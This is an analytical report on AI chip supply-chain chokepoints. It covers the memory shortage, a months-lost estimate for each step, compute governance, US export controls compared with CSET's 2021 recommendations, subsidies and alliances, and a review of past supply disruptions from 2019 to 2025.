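The consultancy IBS estimated in February 2026 that the memory industry could meet 56% to 66% of demand for HBM, 58% to 72% for ordinary DRAM and 78% to 85% for separately sold NAND flash, depending on the period. The European Commission reproduces these estimates. In April Samsung said that the share of orders it could fill had fallen to a record low, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). In October SK Hynix said that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

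Estimates like these depend on what counts as demand. Buyers who expect to get half of what they order have a reason to order double, and sellers benefit when buyers fear a shortage. SK Hynix's contracts offer some protection against inflated orders, because customers commit for about five years and pay deposits. Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* that the contracts cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

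Prices are harder to exaggerate. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while shipments by volume rose only about 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). A unit of memory therefore cost about four and a half times as much. HBM revenue only about doubled. Prices rose most for ordinary DRAM, partly because AI systems that carry out long tasks need more general-purpose processors, which use ordinary memory.

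The shortage had not ended by December 2026, though prices were rising more slowly. 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reports that TrendForce expects DRAM contract prices, including HBM, to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter. About half of all purchases now fall under contracts that cap the price, and makers of phones and computers can't afford much more. TrendForce also expects total shipments to grow. But Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that industry sources expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Both forecasts could be right if Han's sources are mostly buyers without long-term contracts, who get whatever the cloud companies leave.

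Team Group, a Taiwanese company that buys memory chips and builds them into modules, is probably one of these buyers. Herbst (2026) reports in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* that the company's chief executive expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028. Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than it is now, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

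In October 2025, SK Hynix expected HBM to stay in short supply through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, it expected the memory shortage to last through 2030. The later forecast deserves some scepticism because it covers all memory, not just HBM, and comes from a company with an 80% operating margin. But Counterpoint, which doesn't sell memory, also doesn't expect the main new fabs to start production before 2028.

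### The map

Market shares alone don't tell a government how much it would lose if a supplier stopped. A simple estimate also needs the time to replace the supplier and the time before anyone notices. Suppose the leading country's suppliers stop shipping to a customer abroad. The months of AI chip supply lost over the next three years are roughly:

L = s × (R − B)

Here s is the share of supply that stops, R is the number of months until others can replace it (36 at most) and B is the number of months before the supply of AI chips falls. R reflects both barriers to entry and lock-in. B depends on the type of technology, since a fab uses up photoresist but keeps its machines. Epoch AI's production times help to estimate B. Foundries make the logic chips about 16 weeks before a processor ships and the chips are packaged about eight weeks before.

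For foundry work, s is 90%, R is over 36 months and B is about four months, so L = 0.9 × (36 − 4) ≈ 29 months. Most values of R and B are rough guesses, particularly for the packaging materials, where two years allows for a new production line and requalification. In the table, "=" marks a tie, meaning results within two months of each other.

| Step | Leading suppliers (share, date) | Whose law reaches them | Main barrier to entry | R | B | Months lost | Rank by concentration | Rank by all criteria |
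|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA (over 85%, May 2026) | US | Complete tool set that foundries accept | Over 36 | Over 36 | 0 | 9 | 9= |
| Processor design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon (over 90% of HBM use, 2025) | US | Design skill, software | 30 | 0 | 27 | 5= | 1= |
| EUV machines | ASML (100%, 2026) | Netherlands, US | Light source and mirrors | Over 36 | Over 36 | 0 | 1= | 9= |
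| EUV mask blanks | HOYA, AGC (about 93%, June 2026) | Japan | Near-flawless coating | Over 36 | 12 | 22 | 4 | 4= |
| EUV photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and other Japanese firms (about 90% of all photoresist, June 2026) | Japan | Purity, joint development | 30 | 6 | 22 | 5= | 4= |
| Leading-edge foundry | TSMC (about 90%, 2025) | Taiwan, US | Process knowledge, capital | Over 36 | 4 | 29 | 5= | 1= |
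| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung (83%, second quarter 2026) | South Korea, US | Stacking, qualification, capital | Over 36 | 2 | 28 | 10 | 1= |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (100% of CoWoS, 2026) | Taiwan, US | Yield, package redesign | 24 | 2 | 22 | 1= | 4= |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto (about 95%, June 2026) | Japan | Formula, requalification | 24 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 7= |
| Glass cloth | Nittobo (about 90%, June 2026) | Japan | Special glass, fine weaving | 24 | 4 | 18 | 5= | 7= |
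| Other front-end equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and other US firms (about 40%, June 2026) | US | Process knowledge, patents | Over 36 | Over 36 | 0 | 11 | 9= |

The rank by concentration is based on the shares in the table, so it counts Siemens's software as American and all of TSMC's output as Taiwanese. The estimate assumes that the remaining suppliers have no spare capacity, which is realistic in 2026 but wouldn't be in a slump. It also leaves out the likelihood of each stoppage, because nobody has a defensible number for it. A government that trusted Japan much more than the United States would move the Japanese materials down its list.

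### Why the two rankings differ

HBM moves from tenth place to joint first. It has two large South Korean suppliers and a smaller one, Micron, so its concentration is modest for this chain. But Micron has no spare output to replace theirs, and every AI processor needs new stacks. HBM limited AI chip production in 2025, and checking only for monopolies would have missed it.

EUV machines move the other way, from joint first to joint ninth, because a chipmaker that already owns them, such as TSMC, can continue production even if it can't expand. If ASML's engineers also stopped servicing the machines, production might fall within months, and EUV would be near the top of both rankings. It would also be near the top for a chipmaker with no EUV machines, such as a Chinese foundry, because its B is zero and it loses all 36 months.

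The three-year limit also matters because, over ten years, a lack of new design software would probably do more damage than a two-year shortage of glass cloth. Chip companies could keep selling their existing processors without new software, but they would struggle to develop better ones.

Ranking the segments by spending would produce yet another order. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips at the end of 2025, packaging 15% and logic chips only 13% to 14%, according to Epoch AI. Foundry work would therefore rank third, although it is the hardest to replace. The whole design software industry, including licensed design blocks, had revenue of $5.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026). At that rate, its annual sales are less than 3% of the chip industry's.

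Film, glass cloth, mask blanks and photoresist would barely appear on such a map. Yet by the estimate above, losing the glass cloth would remove about two-thirds as many months of supply as losing South Korea's HBM. Merck of Germany and Air Liquide of France hold over half of another small market, for advanced precursors, the chemicals fabs use to grow films a few atoms thick. The European Commission estimates that the whole precursor market was worth €1.7 billion in 2024.

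As with gallium, the small size of these markets may discourage new suppliers. Ajinomoto's film is such a small part of a processor's cost that customers would save little by switching to a rival. Chip companies have much more to lose from a shortage than a new supplier has to gain from preventing one, so they may have to pay for a second supplier themselves.

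## How do maps shape controls, subsidies and alliances over AI chips?

Governments use maps of the chip supply chain to decide which exports to restrict, which factories to subsidise and which countries to bring into alliances. Some researchers also think governments could use the chain's chokepoints to govern AI itself.

### Governing AI through its chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, usually called compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to control than the other two. Data and algorithms are hard to control because anyone who gets a copy can make more. In the 1970s, for instance, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are physical objects, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at the same time.

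Sastry and colleagues attribute four useful properties to compute. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips in a data centre that needs a lot of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can stop others using them. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their performance. A few companies also dominate its supply. A government could therefore see who is developing powerful AI, steer chips towards uses it wants to encourage, and cut off developers who break the rules. One of their suggestions is an international registry of AI chips.

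Some controls on AI chips do not depend on a map of the supply chain. A large data centre is equally visible whoever made its chips, and an engineer can measure a chip's performance without knowing who supplied the photoresist. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

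Across borders, excludability depends on the map of suppliers. A cloud company can always lock a customer out of its own servers, but a government that refuses to export chips excludes the buyer only if nobody else will sell them. Similarly, a registry of the world's AI chips could cover most of them by tracking TSMC's output, but it would miss those that Huawei has made in China. Sastry and colleagues accordingly call concentration a key factor that strengthens the other three properties. Export controls are also most likely to change this property.

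The argument is also limited because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability each year, and some potentially dangerous models, such as specialised biological ones, already need relatively little. Sastry and colleagues propose controlling only data-centre AI chips, which they estimate were less than 1% of the high-end chips made in 2022, and reviewing the thresholds at least once a year.

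### What CSET recommended

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, produced one of the most detailed early maps. In January 2021 it published Khan, Mann and Peterson's description of the chain, along with a policy brief, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021).

For each chokepoint, Khan listed the smallest group of countries that would have to act together to control it. The Netherlands alone could block EUV machines. Blocking immersion lithography would require the Netherlands and Japan, and blocking the equipment for making blank wafers would require Japan, Switzerland, Germany and Austria. A diplomat would find this list more useful than market shares because it shows which governments have to agree.

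Khan preferred controls on equipment to controls on design software because Chinese designers could pirate software, whereas chipmaking machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's engineers to install them. The harder choice was where to set the limit, because a stricter one would raise China's chip costs further but put more equipment revenue at risk. He estimated that a limit at 16 nm would leave China making chips about five times as costly as 5 nm ones for the same work, and that a limit at 28 nm would make them 13 times as costly. He expected Chinese fabs to spend $7.5 billion in 2021 on equipment for 28 nm and below, compared with $1.1 billion for 16 nm and below.

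He was much more lenient about finished chips. He would have denied them to the Chinese military, supercomputing centres and human-rights violators, but allowed most sales for civilian use. Chinese companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, far more than the $15 billion a year China spent subsidizing its own industry. Those sales helped pay for the technological lead he wanted to protect.

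| Khan's advice, January 2021 | Policy by late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Deny Chinese fabs EUV and immersion lithography, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Dutch EUV block since 2019; Dutch and Japanese licences for immersion machines since 2023 | Partial |
| Control other equipment chokepoints | US controls since October 2022, wider since December 2024 | Close |
| Set the limit at 28 or 16 nm | 16 or 14 nm for logic | Close |
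| Presume denial for Chinese fabs, but spare allied-owned fabs in China | The same distinction in the 2022 rules | Close |
| Restrict design software only as a fallback | Narrow control in 2022; a broad halt for several weeks in 2025 | Partial |
| Allow most chip sales for civilian use | Presumed denial of advanced AI chips from 2022; case-by-case review of some since January 2026 | Poor |
| Vet large purchases of cloud computing | Licence rule since November 2026 | Close, but late |
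| None on memory chips | HBM controls since December 2024 | None |

The striking resemblance on equipment doesn't prove that CSET caused the policy. The best-documented link is that CSET staff moved into government. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, joined the White House in March 2021, and Khan later worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department. They presumably took their analysis with them. But a congressional commission on AI gave nearly the same advice on lithography in March 2021, and the Dutch government had stopped renewing ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China in 2019. Several people looking at the same short list of suppliers could easily have reached the same conclusion.

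Khan did not list memory as a chokepoint, and he described the packaging done in China as low in value and a small risk for technology transfer. Four years later, packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the world's output of AI processors. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added HBM to its export controls in December 2024. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) also extended American control over chipmaking equipment built abroad with American technology. Khan had suggested using such legal reach sparingly, partly as a bargaining tool to bring allies into joint controls.

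### The AI Diffusion rule and its replacements

The October 2022 rules kept Nvidia's best processors out of China, so Nvidia designed slightly weaker ones that the rules didn't cover. A year later BIS revised the performance limits to cover them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect that November and also required licences for foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). An exporter therefore needs to know who owns its customer as well as where the chips are going.

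In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, BIS tried to control AI chips almost everywhere. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips with few limits, China and other embargoed countries could buy practically none, and most other countries had quotas. The basic quota was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. The rule also controlled exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

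Microsoft and others objected that quotas would push countries towards Chinese suppliers. In the short run, those suppliers had few chips to export. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would stay in China. The quotas would probably have worked for a while, but they would also have given dozens of countries a reason to want Huawei to succeed.

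The Trump administration never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal text remained for another 18 months, which left companies to decide how much of it to follow, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office whether the press release that suspended the rule was legally a rule.

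BIS removed most of the Diffusion rule on 19 November 2026 and replaced it with limits on remote access to AI chips. Khan had pointed out in 2021 that a Chinese company that can't buy these chips can still rent them from a data centre abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centres count as one. Providers already above this threshold have 90 days to get a licence. In its announcement, BIS (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipments.

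The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H200s, which might draw one megawatt. Sastry and colleagues' argument about detection concerned sites above 100 megawatts, of which they cite an estimate of only about 140 worldwide in 2023. Officials will not be able to find a one-megawatt customer inside a big data centre from satellite pictures, so they will have to rely on the operator's records. This use of compute governance therefore depends more on those records than on the physical nature of chips.

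The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will illegally pass them on. American-owned buyers in those countries are generally exempt. The requirement is a much smaller version of the Diffusion rule's controls on chips in countries that are not themselves the target.

Washington has relaxed its controls on direct sales. Since January 2026, BIS has considered exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). An American laboratory must first test samples. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay chips for American customers or take foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The rule has no separate condition for HBM, although memory has been at least as scarce as foundry capacity.

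Sales of each product to China may not exceed half of its sales in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could have applied to sell up to 500,000 to China, ten times the basic quota the Diffusion rule would have given Switzerland.

Congress wants tighter chip export controls. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). By 8 December 2026, it was in the House's annual defence bill with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip AI chips with a way to verify their location, similar to the hardware mechanisms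 Sastry and colleagues discuss. Beijing had already objected in July, when lawmakers first moved to add the three measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Choosing what to subsidise

Khan also wanted the United States to subsidise leading-edge fabs and to compensate companies for sales lost to export controls, with research funding equal to their lost gross margin. Congress had authorised fab grants just before his brief appeared, so the brief can't have influenced that law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided the money, including $39 billion for manufacturing.

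The government seems to have used the map more to justify this spending than to direct it. About $25 billion went to four companies, Intel, TSMC, Samsung and Micron, mostly for front-end fabs. Packaging received much less, though the Commerce Department awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for an HBM packaging plant in Indiana. Awards to makers of materials were mostly smaller still. That might be reasonable, since fabs cost far more than chemical plants, but a small grant can have a large effect in a small market. A second source of packaging film, for example, would cost a tiny fraction of what a fab costs.

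The programme has changed since 2025. The government converted most of Intel's remaining grants into a stake of about 10% in the company. Congress raised the tax credit for new fabs and equipment factories from 25% to 35%, if construction starts by the end of 2026. On a $20 billion fab the credit could be worth up to $7 billion, more than most of the grants. Any qualifying company can claim it, however many competitors it has, but most chemical makers do not qualify. In December 2025 the department came closer to following a map of the value chain when it offered up to $150 million to xLight, an American start-up developing a new light source for EUV machines.

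The EU's strategic projects also favour fabs. Under the 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can recognise a fab as the first of its kind in Europe, which speeds up permits and helps governments justify aid. Germany is giving €5 billion to the Dresden fab of TSMC and its partners. The EU's auditors warned in April 2025 that Europe would probably have 11.7% of the world chip market in 2030, far below its 20% target. The proposed second Chips Act would widen support to design and technology projects.

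Europe has started paying to fill some of the smaller gaps. Metlen's planned gallium production in Greece became a strategic project under the Critical Raw Materials Act in March 2025. Euronews' *EU bets €525 million on home-grown chip designers* (2026) reported that the EU committed money to chip design start-ups in November 2026. Design is a weakness for Europe, but the sum is modest. The consultancy IBS has estimated that designing a single complex 5 nm chip costs about $540 million. Start-ups often spend much less, but those trying to compete with Nvidia probably cannot.

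### Pax Silica and the dispute over the MATCH Act

Khan wanted a new forum in which seven producers would align their controls: Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, now includes six of these seven producers. Taiwan attended the first summit as a guest. The alliance covers the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres, and its members were due to reach 24 in June 2026, according to Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU that month, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

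A map of inputs explains the newer members better than a map of fabs does. Chile, Argentina and Kazakhstan are mining countries, and a company in Kazakhstan announced plans in 2025 to extract gallium. Costa Rica and Panama hope to attract packaging and testing plants. These countries might give chipmakers more places to buy from, but none of them could help block China's access to lithography.

Pax Silica commits its members to very little, and the Commission has confirmed that the declaration is not legally binding. That may not matter much for a new mine, which mainly needs investors and customers, but a joint export control works only if every important supplier applies it. France has criticised the alliance because it fears that Europe will become more dependent on American technology.

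The MATCH Act, a US bill, would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies, chiefly ASML. On 30 November 2026, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at an EU trade ministers' meeting, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which relays POLITICO. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Zeiss, which supplies ASML's mirrors, warned that the measures could disrupt global supply chains.

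According to Khan's table, a control on immersion lithography fails unless the Netherlands takes part, so to impose one, Washington must persuade or coerce the Dutch. But coercion gives European companies a reason to remove American parts from their machines, and Washington's leverage over ASML comes from those parts.

### Do controls push China to build its own chain?

China has the same incentive on a much larger scale. Sastry and colleagues warned that cutting off Chinese buyers would encourage China to build a supply chain free of American involvement, although they thought building one would be extremely hard. Khan wrote that China could spend more on replacing foreign technology, restrict exports of raw materials or penalise foreign companies, though he thought drastic measures against those companies unlikely. China has since done all three, and its export restrictions have covered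 gallium and germanium.

China was trying to replace foreign suppliers long before 2022, however, and set up its main national chip fund in 2014. The controls probably changed what Chinese fabs buy more than they changed the government's aims. A fab that could buy the best American etching machine used to have little reason to risk an unproven local one. Now it may have to, which gives the local supplier the orders and production experience it lacked. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were also requiring fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

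Chinese equipment suppliers have advanced quickly outside lithography, as Khan expected. AMEC, which makes etching machines, increased its revenue by about 45% in 2024 and by more than a third in 2025. Progress in lithography has been much slower. At the start of 2021, a Shanghai company planned to introduce a 28 nm immersion machine soon. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was still only testing a Chinese machine of this kind. Reuters' sources thought China's EUV prototype could realistically produce its first working chip in 2030. Khan's forecast that China would need at least a decade to develop commercial EUV machines therefore still looks right.

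Chinese fabs have also bought many foreign machines while they could. China accounted for about 15% of ASML's revenue when Khan wrote and about a third of its machine sales in 2025. Controls on the best machines may have encouraged fabs to stock up on the next best.

Khan's other forecast, about logic chips, was too optimistic. He thought China would struggle even to maintain its few fabs at 16 nm and below if the allies controlled the equipment. SMIC instead moved on to 7 nm, and in December 2025 the research company TechInsights found a Huawei phone processor made with a still denser SMIC process. China ranks third in advanced logic capacity in the OECD's 2025 count, though that includes foreign-owned fabs. Khan's forecast assumed equipment controls, but the allies didn't restrict immersion machines until 2023, and SMIC can use those it already owns to print fine patterns in several passes.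 This is slow and wastes more chips, but a subsidised foundry can keep doing it for years.

CXMT's 9% share of worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is the clearest sign of substitution. The 2022 controls were meant to keep Chinese companies from making DRAM at 18 nm or below, yet TechInsights found CXMT selling 16 nm chips by early 2025. HBM has been harder to replace. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2025 that CXMT could make about two million stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C processor needs eight stacks and two logic chips, so CXMT's output would be enough for about 250,000 processors. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to have up to 1.6 million logic chips that year, enough for 800,000 processors.

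Imported stockpiles could fill much of that gap for a time. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped seven million HBM stacks to Chinese customers just before the HBM controls, enough for 875,000 of Huawei's processors. When a government spends months negotiating a control, the target can stockpile in the meantime, and a map that records only who makes HBM won't show those stockpiles.

It is hard to say how much of China's progress the controls caused, because CXMT has also benefited from a worldwide memory shortage and SMIC from years of subsidies. But relaxing the controls doesn't seem to reverse their effect. In September 2025, Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia processor that Washington allowed them to have. Permission to buy again does little to reassure a government that has decided a foreign supplier is unreliable.

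### Is a delay worth having?

Supporters of controls reply that the controls don't need to stop China for good. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in some technologies, including advanced chips, America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, a few years' delay is worth having even if China eventually makes everything itself.

Suppose China wants two million AI processors a year and can make 200,000 in the first year, and its output then doubles annually until it meets demand:

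| Year | Wanted | Made in China | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 million | 0.2 million | 1.8 million |
| 2 | 2.0 million | 0.4 million | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 2.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 2.0 million | 1.6 million | 0.4 million |
| 5 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million | 0 |
| **Total** | 10.0 million | 5.0 million | 5.0 million |

Even with very fast substitution, a complete embargo halves China's supply of processors over the five years. The resulting delay could be very valuable if AI systems improve enough in that time to give the leader a lasting military or economic advantage, or if the leader uses the time to make AI safer. If neither happens, the United States will have lost a large customer and gained a competitor.

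The embargo has no effect after year five. Without it, China might have kept buying American processors for ten years or more, and Washington could have saved the threat of a cut-off for a crisis, such as one over Taiwan. A government therefore has to choose between causing a shortage now and keeping the threat for later. Khan's approach aims for both by denying China chipmaking machines while still selling it most chips. This is probably the better use of the map, because the machines take longest to replace and chip sales keep Chinese buyers dependent. It works less well if a government fears China having the chips themselves, as Washington mostly has since 2022.

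Delaying China's progress in chipmaking is less useful to anyone who wants to use compute to govern AI internationally. A registry of AI chips, or an agreement to limit the largest training runs, would need to cover Chinese developers too. As long as these developers depend on TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML, other governments can count most of their chips and have something to offer in return for cooperation. If China completes its own supply chain, an agreement would have to rely on inspections inside China, which would require Beijing's consent.

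## Have the maps foreseen real disruptions?

In designing export controls, subsidies and alliances, governments rely on maps to show where supply could fail. Five disruptions since 2019 allow a rough check of those maps. Governments had few detailed maps before 2021, so for the earlier events the test is whether a map based on the facts available at the time would have shown the risk.

### Japan's chemical licences, 2019

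In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of any of three chemicals: EUV photoresist, hydrogen fluoride (which fabs use for etching and cleaning) and fluorinated polyimide (a film for displays). South Korea's supreme court had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War, and many people saw the new requirement as retaliation. Japan said it was worried that South Korea's export controls were lax.

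South Korea's dependence on Japan was publicly known. Japan supplied over 90% of South Korea's imports of photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, and over 40% of its imported hydrogen fluoride. Photoresist would have stood out on a map for both market concentration and barriers to entry. Hydrogen fluoride would probably have ranked lower because more countries make it, although Japanese companies dominated the market for the purest grades.

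South Korean chipmakers reported no lost production. Japan approved the first photoresist shipment in August and lifted the special requirement in March 2023. Samsung also bought photoresist from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR co-owned a plant. Such a purchase appears in trade statistics as diversification away from Japan, even though the supplier was still partly Japanese-owned.

Hydrogen fluoride proved easier to replace than photoresist. South Korean companies were making high-purity grades within about a year, and imports from Japan fell by nearly 90% between 2018 and 2022. Japan still supplied more than three-quarters of South Korea's imported photoresist in 2022, even though Dongjin Semichem's EUV resist had passed Samsung's tests by then. A map that scored how easily each input could be replaced would therefore have ranked the two chemicals correctly.

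The dispute is much weaker evidence of what a real embargo would do, because Japan never imposed one. The European Commission cites it as a sign of how vulnerable fabs are to losing Japanese photoresist. That is a fair description of the threat, but the dispute doesn't show how much damage a cutoff would do. The Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride were probably the clearest losers, because their South Korean customers learned to manage without them.

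### The car chip shortage, 2021 and 2022

In spring 2020 carmakers closed their factories because of the pandemic and cancelled chip orders. Makers of laptops, games consoles and network equipment took the capacity. Car sales then recovered sooner than expected, and carmakers had to wait behind these other customers for chips. By September few fabs had free production lines, and even one that did would have needed until the new year to fill a new order, because a car chip takes roughly three to four months to go from blank wafer to tested part.

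Several disruptions made the shortage worse in 2021. A winter storm stopped fabs in Texas in February, a fire damaged a Renesas fab in Japan in March, and pandemic restrictions closed packaging plants in Malaysia during the summer. Cerutti and Nardo also list that year's drought in Taiwan as a cause. TSMC used about 200,000 tonnes of water a day at its Taiwanese sites, but it brought in extra water by lorry and kept producing, so the drought probably contributed little.

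A map would have shown a real weakness in the supply of car chips. The research company IHS Markit estimated in early 2021 that TSMC made about 70% of the microcontrollers in cars. Carmakers can't easily change a chip once they have designed it into a model, and foundries had little reason to build new capacity for old nodes. But TSMC did not fail. It said it would make 60% more microcontrollers in 2021 than in 2020. Demand grew faster, and a list of suppliers doesn't show when customers will all want more at once.

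According to the European Commission, German car output in 2021 was 34% lower than in 2019, and the lowest since 1975. The chip shortage caused only part of that fall, since German production was already declining before the pandemic. Allianz estimates that the shortage cost the European car industry over €100 billion, which makes it by far the most expensive of the five disruptions. The memory shortage that began in 2025 has the same basic cause, which is that demand grew beyond what factories could produce.

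### The neon scare, 2022

Deep ultraviolet lithography machines use lasers filled with a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Steelworks collect crude neon as a by-product when they separate oxygen from air, and specialist companies purify it. The consultancy TECHCET estimated that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, supplied 40% to 50% of the world's chip-grade neon. Much of their crude gas came from Russian steelworks, as Cerutti and Nardo note. Both companies stopped work after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

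The usual tests probably wouldn't have flagged neon. If Ukraine had 45% of the market, it contributed 45² = 2,025 to the HHI. The total would have passed the EU's cut-off of 4,000 only if the rest of the supply was also concentrated, for example if another country had about 44%. Ukraine was also well below the 65% threshold. Customs data would have helped little, because the EU's trade code for neon also covers krypton and xenon. An analyst would have needed to ask gas companies where they bought their crude neon, and then notice that one war could interrupt both the supply of crude gas and its purification.

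Neon prices rose to several times their earlier level, but no large chipmaker reported stopping production for lack of neon. Fabs had stocks, and Chinese producers could supply more. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO had begun producing neon with a local gas company just before Russia invaded Ukraine, and by October 2022 SK Hynix was getting 40% of its neon from domestic sources. Chipmakers had also learned from 2014, when Russia's seizure of Crimea sharply raised neon prices and gave them a reason to find more suppliers and use less neon.

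Neon is the same gas wherever it comes from, and once a supplier can reach the right purity, a fab has much less to adjust than it would with a new photoresist. An analyst who looked only at the technology would have predicted a disaster, because a fab can't run deep ultraviolet lithography without neon.

### Gallium and germanium, from 2023

Of these disruptions, those to gallium and germanium supplies were the best predicted. Both metals had been on the EU's list of critical raw materials since 2011. China produced about 98% of the world's raw gallium, according to Cerutti and Nardo, and around 79% of the world's germanium, according to the European Commission. Some of the EU's dependence on China was easy to miss. Germany supplied 35% of the gallium used in the EU, but German companies made it by refining raw gallium from China, so a map that included only the last supplier would have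 made this supply look safely European.

China announced on 3 July 2023 that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August. Shipments resumed as officials issued licences. In December 2024 China banned sales of both metals to the United States, then suspended the ban in November 2025.

The European Commission says the licences raised prices by around 20%, but this figure comes from a 2024 market report and excludes later increases. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that germanium cost nearly $5,000 a kilogram, compared with just over $1,000 at the start of 2023. Even increases of that size cost chipmakers little. If the price of gallium rose fivefold, the EU's 2023 imports of the unwrought metal would cost only €28 million more. The greater danger is a shortage, but no large European fab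 has reported stopping production for lack of gallium.

The warning had little effect on policy. Germany's gallium plant at Stade stopped production five years after the EU first listed the metal as critical, and the Greek replacement isn't due to reach full output until 2028. A better map would not have helped much, because the existing one already showed the risk.

### Nexperia, from September 2025

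Nexperia makes some of the simplest chips in a car, including diodes and small transistors. A diode protects other components by letting current flow in only one direction. A small transistor switches a current on and off, for instance to run a window motor. Nexperia sells over 100 billion such parts a year for about $2 billion, an average of about two cents each.

Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sends most of them to Dongguan in southern China, where a plant cuts, packages and tests the chips. The head of its Chinese business says in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of the company's shipments came from Dongguan before the dispute. Many of those chips then went back to Europe.

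Governments knew that Nexperia's ownership was a problem. The Chinese company Wingtech had taken control of it in 2019. Britain ordered Nexperia to sell a chip factory in Wales in November 2022 on national security grounds. The United States put Wingtech on a trade blacklist in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would have included Nexperia.

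The Dutch economy minister intervened the next day. On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes within companies, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put a custodian in charge of nearly all the company's shares. China responded within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites.

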